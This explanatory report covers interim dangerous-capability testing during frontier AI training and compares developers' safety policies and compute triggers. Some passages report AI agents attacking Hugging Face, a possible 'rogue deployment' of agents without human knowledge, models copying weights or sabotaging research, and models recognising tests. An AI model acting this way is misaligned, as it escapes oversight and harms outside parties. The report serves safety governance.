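# Interim capability assessments during frontier AI training runs

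## What is an interim capability assessment, and why do one?

An interim capability assessment is a test for dangerous abilities that a developer runs on an AI model before its training has finished. Testers take a saved copy of the partly trained model and try to find out whether it could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. These assessments are for frontier models, which a developer expects to match or exceed the most capable models in existence. In the better-known pre-release test, the developer examines a finished or nearly finished model.

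A worrying result can lead the developer to tighten security for the rest of the run, limit which employees may use the model, or stop training. Few people in the field dispute that someone should test a model for dangerous abilities before its public release. It is harder to decide how much earlier testing should begin, because an unfinished model can already do damage but is awkward to test.

### The stages of a run

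A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that encode nothing useful when training starts. In pretraining, usually the longest stage, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next piece of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a predictor on a very large body of data, and most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence.

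A run of this size takes weeks or months, and the engineers save the weights at intervals. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is normally used to resume training after a crash. But a checkpoint is also a complete model, so testers can assess it on other machines without pausing the training run.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The developer teaches it to do so in later training, partly from worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of checks, and a score determines how its weights change. The model often has tools and can run code at this stage, so it can take actions for the first time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes keeping models at this stage in sandboxes, closed computing environments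 with no live internet access, because the company cannot yet fully rely on the models' own good behaviour. Testers can also test checkpoints from RL, but they have to choose among them because developers often make numerous versions from one pretrained model, according to the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Next, the company's staff use the model for practical work, and then customers get it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research into internal use, and another before release.

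The transitions between these stages are natural times to test a model. Microsoft, for example, has committed to running a quick test during pretraining, another when pretraining ends, and another before deployment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes this commitment in its comparison of twelve companies' policies. The report is by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A test at the end of pretraining counts as interim because RL comes later and may change the model a great deal.

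### Thresholds, compute and two depths of test

Testers choose what to look for based on the developer's capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted in December 2025 had a threshold named CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon.

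OpenAI sets two capability levels in each field it tracks. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Critical rule is of little use unless someone tests the model during development.

Developers also need a way to decide when a model has changed enough to need another test. A common measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The Frontier Model Forum treats it as a proxy for capability and as one possible trigger for testing capability directly. It recommends counting every operation equally and excluding branches of the run that the developer discarded. Effective compute also accounts for improvements in method, which a raw count does not. If a better algorithm needs half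 as many operations to get the same result, a run of the same size counts as twice the effective compute. In Anthropic's policy, as METR quoted it, a fourfold rise in effective compute since the last fully tested model was one sign that a new full test was due.

Developers cannot fully test every checkpoint, so they use two levels of testing. A screening test takes little effort and is mostly automated. A typical example is a set of graduate-level biology questions that a script can mark. If the new model scores below an older one that the developer already considers safe, the testers may stop there. A comprehensive assessment adds harder tests, expert judgement and a written report. It may include a trial in which some novices attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help and others without it, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds.

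The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the Forum's members, reports that automated comparisons take days. Testing a model that is close to a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something unexpected turns up. The Forum doubts that developers can run trials with human participants on every model, because these trials are so demanding. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly distinguishes between "lighter-touch" evaluations at set points throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

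At either depth, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless the testers have tried hard to raise the score. This effort, called elicitation, uses prompting, tools and extra training to bring out the most a model can do. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a virology test however much it knows. Testers therefore use a version without the refusals, because someone who stole the model, or a user with a clever prompt, could get past them too. Even thorough elicitation may fall short, and OpenAI's policy treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what the model can do.

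### Assessment, monitoring and loss

An assessment measures what a model could do if somebody pushed it, while monitoring tracks what the model is doing now. Monitors check a working model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble and alert staff, who can step in. OpenAI writes that it now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal one where they use tools, a change that followed an attack by its own agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Monitoring cannot replace assessment, because a model may have an ability for months without using it where a monitor would notice. Monitoring is still needed, because a capability score does not reveal a break-in that is under way.

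Engineers also watch the training metrics, above all the loss. Loss is the average penalty for a model's predictions, and it is higher when the model gave a low probability to the piece of text that came next. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Both metrics take almost no extra work to collect and are available from the first hours of training, long before the model can answer exam questions. The Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring perplexity on scientific or technical texts as an early sign of growing knowledge in a field.

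It is hard to infer a model's abilities from its loss. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. On the company's main evaluation set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could use step-by-step reasoning productively. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it considers transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki concedes that nobody could predict which ability would appear at which figure. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

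The measure also covers only pretraining, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close, although almost three years of progress separate the two models, and he infers that nearly all of OpenAI's gains in that period came from later training. A developer watching only this number would have seen very little change. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, an objection that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to Microsoft's AI chief. Developers can use loss to help decide which checkpoints to test, but they still need the tests to detect dangerous abilities.

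### The case for testing before training ends

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, January 2025) argues that a powerful model can harm outsiders while it is still on the company's own servers, whereas cars and toys mainly endanger the customer, so testing them just before sale is suitable. Someone may steal the model's weights, employees may secretly misuse it for ideological or practical reasons, and the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to machines outside the company's control. METR thinks this last danger could arise even during training.

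The risk of theft justifies the earliest assessments, because weights can be stolen while a model is still training. A company can end misuse of a public model by taking it offline, and misuse by staff by withdrawing their access. But stopping a training run doesn't remove weights that already exist, which is why METR calls training much less reversible than deployment. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability only at the end of a run may have spent weeks protecting the weights with security meant for a less dangerous model.

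Safeguards also take time to build, and a developer that sees a model approaching a threshold can start building them before the model reaches it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, early assessment makes that planning more efficient and may reduce the total amount of testing. If a mid-run result confirms a concern, the developer can raise security for the rest of training, change who has access, and add technical restrictions before any employee uses the model.

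Two reports in 2026 made the danger less hypothetical. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model not yet released, might meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. Staff had already put those agents to work, so the finding is a strong reason to test models before internal use but a weaker reason to test them halfway through pretraining.

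### The case for waiting

Partially trained models are hard to test well. A benchmark may reveal little about an early checkpoint that has had no fine-tuning, because a model that cannot yet follow instructions will fail whatever it has learned. Testers then cannot tell whether an ability is missing or will be brought out by later training, so a low score may be falsely reassuring. The Frontier Model Forum calls it challenging to extrapolate from early checkpoints to the finished model. Some developers were trying a more modest approach, testing a checkpoint close to the final version and using automated measurements to confirm that little had changed since. In April 2025 the Forum judged even those methods not yet reliable.

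A late test may also catch most of the danger. People with few resources generally need wide access to a model before they can do much harm with it, so a developer can deal with that risk close to release. METR grants that testing before deployment can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by outside users and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. At minimum, METR asks for a test before widespread internal use, which a developer could run without testing any checkpoints mid-training. Companies that increase capability in small, planned steps should also meet fewer surprises, which makes waiting less risky for them.

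Much of the disagreement goes away once the dangers are sorted by the moment at which each can first do harm.

| Danger | Harm becomes possible | Latest test that helps |
|---|---|---|
| People with few resources misuse the model | On wide release | Before release |
| Employees misuse the model | On internal use | Before internal use |
| The model acts without authorization while staff use it | On internal use | Before internal use |
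| The model acts without authorization in training | In RL, once it has tools | Before or during RL |
| A well-resourced thief takes the weights | Once a checkpoint has the ability | During training, pretraining included |

A test before internal use deals with the first three rows. Only the last two need anything earlier, and a test can help more with one than the other. A test helps against theft only if the developer responds with better security. A developer that protected the weights heavily from the start would get much the same benefit without knowing what the model could do. The case for testing is then mainly economic, because heavy security is a burden and developers would like to know when they need it.

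Unauthorized action becomes a concern later in training, during RL. In pretraining, the model only predicts data and has nothing to act with. Once RL is well under way, it has tools and follows instructions well enough for tests to be informative. The objection that partially trained models are hard to test therefore applies most to pretraining checkpoints, where theft is the main worry, and much less to RL checkpoints. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

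## What have developers promised to do, and when?

A promise to test a model during training covers when the test is due and what the developer must do if the result is bad. Nearly all such promises are in safety policies that developers wrote themselves and can change, although some laws and international commitments now require large developers to have and publish one.

In an early edition of its comparison, METR found that three companies' policies had much in common. The companies typically planned to test models before deployment, during training and after deployment, and they set conditions for halting development if their safeguards fell short. They have since revised their policies repeatedly, and the testing schedules have become looser. Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause. OpenAI dropped its schedule in 2025, but after a serious incident in 2026 it drafted much stricter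 rules for one stage of training.

### Anthropic

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The company promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even if that happened in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test them every three months, to catch improvements that use little compute. For example, better tools or a short period of fine-tuning can make a finished model considerably more capable.

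The required response depended on a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level set out the security and deployment safeguards needed for a given degree of danger. A model with the abilities of the next level needed that level's safeguards. If they weren't ready, Anthropic accepted that it would have to temporarily pause training more powerful models. The company presented this as a strength of the scheme, since resuming scaling meant solving the safety problem that had caused the pause.

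Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024 and doubled the calendar interval to six months. Anthropic had finished its previous round of tests three days late, after giving its testers more time for elicitation. Anthropic (2026) says it chose the longer interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The company also admitted that it could not confidently show, with its techniques, that a passed test covered a sixfold growth in effective compute, the safety buffer in version 1.0. It also learned from the first year that the policy needed more flexibility.

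Version 2 also added a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which is version 2.2, testers first checked whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if its gains on automated tests in risky fields amounted to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second criterion because it had no metric for how much these improvements add. A model that met neither criterion needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of the policy, ordered a comprehensive assessment.

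In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, even allowing for ordinary improvements after training. If it could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, adopt the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and test again to find out whether the model needed even stronger ones. Anthropic used this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them.

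Anthropic promised to take interim measures if a model needed safeguards that did not exist yet. If these were not enough, it would replace the model in public use with a weaker one, or delete the weights. It also promised to compare the next model, during pretraining, with the one that needed stronger security. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would pause its training until that security was in place.

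Even so, version 2 promised less mid-run testing than version 1.0 had. The rules for the preliminary assessment covered "both new and existing models, as needed" and no longer mentioned a fourfold increase in the middle of a run. Anthropic had to compare models during pretraining only if an earlier model needed stronger security than it had. Otherwise, a new model could go through all of pretraining without the policy clearly requiring a test.

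Changes to the safeguards can matter as much as changes to the schedule, because a developer has less reason to stop when the standard is easier to meet. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier version explicitly exempted Anthropic from defending against only one kind of insider, a highly sophisticated one controlled by a state. The new version exempted it from defending against any sophisticated insider and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard.

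In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. But it conceded that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised not to rely on that judgement alone, but to write a report on the risk of sabotage by each future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

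Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Under version 3.0, it publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps with detailed safety goals and, every three to six months, Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. The new version dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

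Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it would help nobody for the company to stop training while its competitors pressed ahead. A pause by the more careful developer may indeed leave the world no safer if a rival reaches the same capabilities a few months later with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic also had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise that lapses whenever rivals are close will rarely constrain a developer. Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern, arguing that without a threshold that forces a decision, danger can grow gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

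In version 3.1 of its policy, effective 2 April 2026, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even where the policy does not require it. Anthropic describes the addition as a clarification of what was already true under version 3.0, which is correct, since any company may stop its own work. Version 2 had specified a result that would require a pause, but the decision now rests wholly with Anthropic.

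Version 3.1 also tightened the definition of the new AI research threshold. A model reaches it when AI doubles the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace happen in one. Anthropic clarified that doubling its researchers' productivity is not enough. This threshold is hard to test on a checkpoint because it depends on how the pace of the whole field changes once the model is in use.

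Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The Trust helps choose Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company. In version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, Anthropic refined how it updates the risk assessments of individual models between reports. The reports cover deployed models, however, so the reporting cycle does not by itself require anyone to test a checkpoint halfway through pretraining.

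Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, the work of making AI systems more powerful. This gives testers time with the model before it helps build its successor. The delay comes too late to protect earlier checkpoints from theft or to catch unauthorized action during RL.

### OpenAI

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. OpenAI would test its models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough had occurred. The compute interval was shorter than the one Anthropic had set. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a round of tests in which testers would first fine-tune the model for the dangerous capability, to bring out the worst it could do, and then test versions with and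 without safeguards.

OpenAI graded the results on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. It would deploy a model only if the score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and would develop a model further only if that score was High or lower. If a model remained Critical despite every available safeguard, OpenAI could therefore work on it only to make it safer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked having separate thresholds for deployment and further training. The summary described the thresholds as too high and expressed hope that OpenAI would lower them in the finished version.

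*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* judged OpenAI's doubling rule wiser than a fourfold interval, if the company could stick to it. It cited in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argued that something just as important might appear over a threefold increase or less, and that a fourfold interval could then miss it.

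Sixteen months later OpenAI dropped the doubling rule. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not mention the rule, but it explains that compute had become a poor guide because advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI had therefore built a growing set of automated tests that could keep up, and experts would still study some models in depth to check that the tests measured the right things. The new framework mainly covered frontier models that OpenAI planned to release, more capable agents, and updates that brought an unexpectedly large gain, so in practice an upcoming launch would usually be the reason for a test.

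The update narrowed the framework in other ways. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and had left this off its list of changes. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, planning to address it through other policies, and moved nuclear and radiological risks into a research category for risks it studies but does not yet track against thresholds. Test results in these areas no longer trigger safeguards under the framework.

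For the fields that remained, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still required safeguards for Critical models during development. The framework's tables also require OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has worked out which safeguards would meet the Critical standard. On paper, this is a firmer commitment to stop than anything in Anthropic's current policy. Its weakness is that a company that tests mainly before launches may learn late that a model in training has become Critical.

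The framework also gives OpenAI discretion over its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's internal safety leaders, recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause harder to use than Anthropic's exception for a developer without a clear lead, though OpenAI judges whether they are met.

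OpenAI's next policy document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, added little about assessing models during training. OpenAI wrote it to comply with new laws, and applies its assessments to models deployed externally. It includes internal deployment only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

The larger change came after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the first signs that Astra might be Critical. In August OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than its existing Preparedness Framework. It began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour (the model acting as its developers intend) throughout training. It also set a rule for pausing RL training and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as an earlier one, Sol. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30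 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because a model's behaviour triggers the rule, staff can pause a run between two capability tests.

OpenAI's safety-case guidelines of 28 September 2026 went further. In industries such as aviation, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. 卜 describes how the procedure would work for RL in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Before a frontier RL run starts or continues, the training team completes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond.

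The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. The senior leader responsible for the run is also accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.

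Approval can lapse during the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If staff discover something that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, they must immediately start a plan for pausing all training that depends on that safety case. This gives the training team a reason to keep the evidence current after the first approval.

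Most of that evidence differs in kind from a capability assessment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes some of it. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set the levels of recognition that would block further progress. They should also use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes and surrounding systems, after analysing whether it is safe to do so, and repair any gaps they find. The main concern is whether the model will behave and the sandbox will hold, which makes sense for a developer that already assumes its model is dangerous.

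These are guidelines, and OpenAI has not finished implementing them. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they require no review during pretraining, when the model is already at risk of theft.

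Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the full version a good aspirational list and thought it would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI carried it out. He most wanted to add a rule that counts an attempted breach as an incident even when a safeguard has prevented it or the model has strategically given up. Ideally, he would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all. He doubted that completing the whole list would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

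The individual veto still makes it easier to stop a run than under the 2025 framework, which let OpenAI's leadership overrule its safety advisers. A single executive can now do so, but no particular test result requires anyone to use the veto.

In November 2026 OpenAI placed these rules within the three stages of its safety reviews: research, internal deployment and external deployment. At each stage the company evaluates both the model and its safeguards, and considers whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. Training happens in the research stage, so much of the danger from theft arises before the internal deployment review. The safety cases for RL have to cover part of that earlier period.

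OpenAI has also made it quicker to carry out a decision to stop. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a system named Control Room can cut off further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models, so each research team does not need its own way to shut down.

### Google DeepMind and the other developers

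In its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it was "aiming" to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The tests were meant to give early warning before a model reached a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a capability threshold. If a model triggered the warning before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

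The second version, of February 2025, dropped the two figures. Google DeepMind now intended to regularly evaluate its most powerful models and any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. It would assess models before and during training "where appropriate". Under the framework, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan, which a body such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviews and approves. The plan might include a pause, which the company decides on case by case. A third version, in September 2025, extended safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research. Like OpenAI's stage reviews, this moved a check earlier, from public release to internal use.

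Microsoft ties its tests to stages of a model's life, including pretraining, and gives no compute figures. It also promises in its 2025 framework that if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can. Microsoft's commitments therefore cover pretraining more clearly than Anthropic's or OpenAI's current ones.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to monitor a model's performance throughout development and to run further evaluations when certain indicators suggested a need. It typically repeats the evaluations as a model nears or completes its training. If a model reaches Meta's critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk, it will stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. Amazon promised ongoing evaluations, "including during training", but its main commitment on results is not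 to release a model that exceeds a critical capability threshold unless appropriate safeguards are in place.

xAI is the exception among these companies in giving exact numbers for results. Its framework of August 2025 includes, for example, a limit on how often a model may lie in a benchmark for honesty: less than half the time. This is a condition for deployment, so it does not determine when xAI must test a model that is still in training.

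### Judgement in place of numbers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic once set their tests by growth in effective compute, with a new test due each time it grew by a factor of two, four or six, depending on the developer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped their figures in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its figure when it rewrote its policy in 2026. Developers now largely use judgement instead of numerical triggers to decide when to test a model during training.

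The companies have some good reasons for this. A compute figure is a poor measure of progress in a model that improved through better reasoning or better tools, and a fixed deadline can worsen the test it is meant to guarantee. Anthropic's evaluation was three days late, and the extra time improved the tests, so the rule had flagged something harmless. However, Anthropic could recognise and disclose the lapse only because it had promised a date. If a company promises to test "regularly" or "where appropriate", neither its staff nor outsiders can easily tell when a test is overdue.

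The policies still specify some time periods, but none of them determines when a partly trained model is next due for a capability test. Anthropic's policy sets a 14-day wait and an interval of three to six months between Risk Reports, and OpenAI's gives staff half an hour to rule out a false alarm.

OpenAI's review before an RL run restores some of the auditability of the old triggers. An auditor can check whether a safety case existed on the day a run started and who approved it, without having to agree on a measure of effective compute. The review is harder to apply to a run that lasts months. The team needs a valid safety case to continue, and how well this works depends largely on how often someone must reassess the model before renewing the safety case.

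| Developer | First promise | Present promise | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: test at every 4x in effective compute, mid-run included, and every 3 months | 2026: Risk Reports on deployed models every 3–6 months; 14-day wait before use in capability research | No firm duty to pause if it lacks a significant lead; free to pause at its own discretion |
| OpenAI | 2023: test at every 2x in effective compute, and before, during and after training | 2026: safety case before a frontier RL run starts or continues (being put into practice); safety review between stages | Safeguards during development at the Critical level; any senior reviewer can veto an RL run |
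| Google DeepMind | 2024: aim to test at every 6x in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: regular tests; assessment during training where appropriate | A response plan that a governance body approves |
| Microsoft | 2025: quick test during pretraining, at its end and before deployment | Same framework | Pause development and deployment if it cannot mitigate the risk |
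| Meta | 2025: monitor throughout development; repeat tests near the end of training | Same framework | Stop development at the critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk |
| Amazon | 2025: ongoing tests, including during training | Same framework | No deployment above a critical threshold without safeguards |
| xAI | 2025: benchmark limits for deployment | Same framework | Meet the limits before deployment |

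## How much can a model change between two tests?

A capability test measures one checkpoint, and training usually continues during the test. By the time the testers report, the developer may have a more capable model than the one they tested. How much more capable depends on what triggers testing, how long the test takes and how fast the training run progresses.

### A worked example

Suppose the last fully tested model took 1 unit of effective compute to train, and a new run reaches 16 units in 100 days, at a steady 0.16 units a day. Under a 2x rule, the developer must test each time effective compute doubles, so tests are due on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100. Under a 4x rule, they are due on days 25 and 100. Under a 6x rule, the only test is due on day 37.5, because the next would be due at 36 units and the run ends at 16.

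Tests also take time. Suppose the developer follows the 4x rule and its testers spend 14 days on the checkpoint from day 25. When they report on day 39, they have tested a 4-unit model, but the run has reached 6.24 units.

A safety buffer is meant to make this growth acceptable. In 2023, Anthropic said it designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached a dangerous level of capability. It aimed for a buffer large enough that a model that barely passed would need a sixfold increase in effective compute to become dangerous. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the fourfold increase between tests so that training could safely continue during a test.

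In the example, the last tested model passed at 1 unit, so its result covers the new run up to 6 units. The run reaches 6 units on day 37.5, and the testers report a day and a half later, so in between the developer is training a model that no test result covers.

The general condition follows from the same sum. At the start of a test, effective compute has grown by the trigger interval since the last tested model. It then grows further during the test, and the product of the two factors must stay within the buffer. So:

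growth during the test ≤ safety buffer ÷ trigger interval

A sixfold buffer and a fourfold interval allow the model to grow by at most a factor of 1.5 during the test. Between day 25 and day 39, it grows by a factor of 1.56.

| Rule | Tests due on days | Growth allowed during a test, with a 6x buffer | Longest possible first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12.5, 25, 50, 100 | 3x | 25 days |
| 4x | 25, 100 | 1.5x | 12.5 days |
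| 6x | 37.5 | None | 0 days |

Under the 2x rule, a 14-day test fits easily within the buffer. But the second test is due to start on day 25, before the first ends on day 26.5, so the developer needs a second team of testers or must start the second test late. Under the 6x rule, the developer must stop training as soon as the test begins.

In a steady run, the first test is the hardest to fit in, because 14 days of training add 56 percent to the model's effective compute after day 25 but would add only 14 percent after day 100. If the developer doubles its computing power and finishes in 50 days, the first test under the 4x rule can last only 6.25 days. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that testing and the resulting decision should ideally take no more than about a month. In the 100-day run, a 30-day test that began on day 25 would end with the model at 8.8 units.

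These calculations assume the worst case, in which the last model scored just below the warning level. A model that scored far below it has more room to improve, so overrunning the buffer may do no harm. To allow for this, Anthropic's 2023 rules had the company check during a pause whether the test had been too cautious. If the model had already passed the real danger level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

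### Measuring effective compute

The example assumes that the developer knows how much effective compute the run has used. Raw compute is fairly easy to count. The Frontier Model Forum accepts either putting the model's design into a formula or multiplying the days of chip use by the chip's peak speed. It also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent.

Developers have to infer effective compute from performance. They can train several models of different sizes with an older method, plot performance against compute, and find the amount of compute at which the line matches the new checkpoint's performance. In 2025 Anthropic planned to measure performance on a weighted mixture of datasets in relevant fields such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question.

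An underestimate uses up the same margin as a slow test. Suppose a better algorithm has doubled the value of each operation and the developer has not noticed. The developer thinks the run reaches 4 units on day 50, but the true figure is 8, so the model has exceeded the sixfold buffer before the test starts. Under the 4x rule, if the true figure is 1.5 times the estimate, the developer has no time left to test while training continues.

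Errors of this kind are plausible, because the estimate depends on the data used to measure loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. With loss measured on C4, both groups showed the same relationship between loss and scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. With loss measured on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss. On a question-answering benchmark, switching from C4 to code reversed which group seemed better.

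Some evidence supports using loss as a measure of capability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if the model's size or design changes. This helps a developer that compares runs on identical data, but the data can change even within a single run. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a model pretrained in five stages. The second added questions, answers and instructions, and the third added data resembling records of an AI agent at work. A trend line fitted to the first stage may therefore not hold in the third.

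A checkpoint also lacks the fine-tuning of a finished model, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that performance might not rise linearly with compute in the middle of training. A checkpoint taken 4 units into a 16-unit run may therefore do worse on a test than a model that finished training at 4 units. If so, a developer that infers effective compute from performance will underestimate how far the run has progressed.

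### Gains with little or no extra training compute

Some improvements add little to a model's training compute. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few basic tools and had it attempt SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. It solved about 33 percent. Without any further training of the model, the best publicly known system built around it solved 62.2 percent, with better tools and instructions and more computation per problem.

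RL causes a similar problem. Suppose the developer in the example follows its 16 units of pretraining with RL that uses one more unit. Compute rises by about 6 percent, far too little to trigger a test under any of the three rules, but the model may have learned to use tools and work through long tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to large differences in reasoning and instruction-following among models with similar training compute. It attributes them partly to training after pretraining, which weakens the link between pretraining compute and final performance.

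Anthropic tried to allow for such gains in its 2023 thresholds. A model counted as dangerous if it could reach the danger level after further improvement that took less than 1 percent of the resources used to train it. For a 16-unit model that is 0.16 units, or about a day of the run. That is ample for better prompts and light fine-tuning, but the RL stage in the example uses six times as much.

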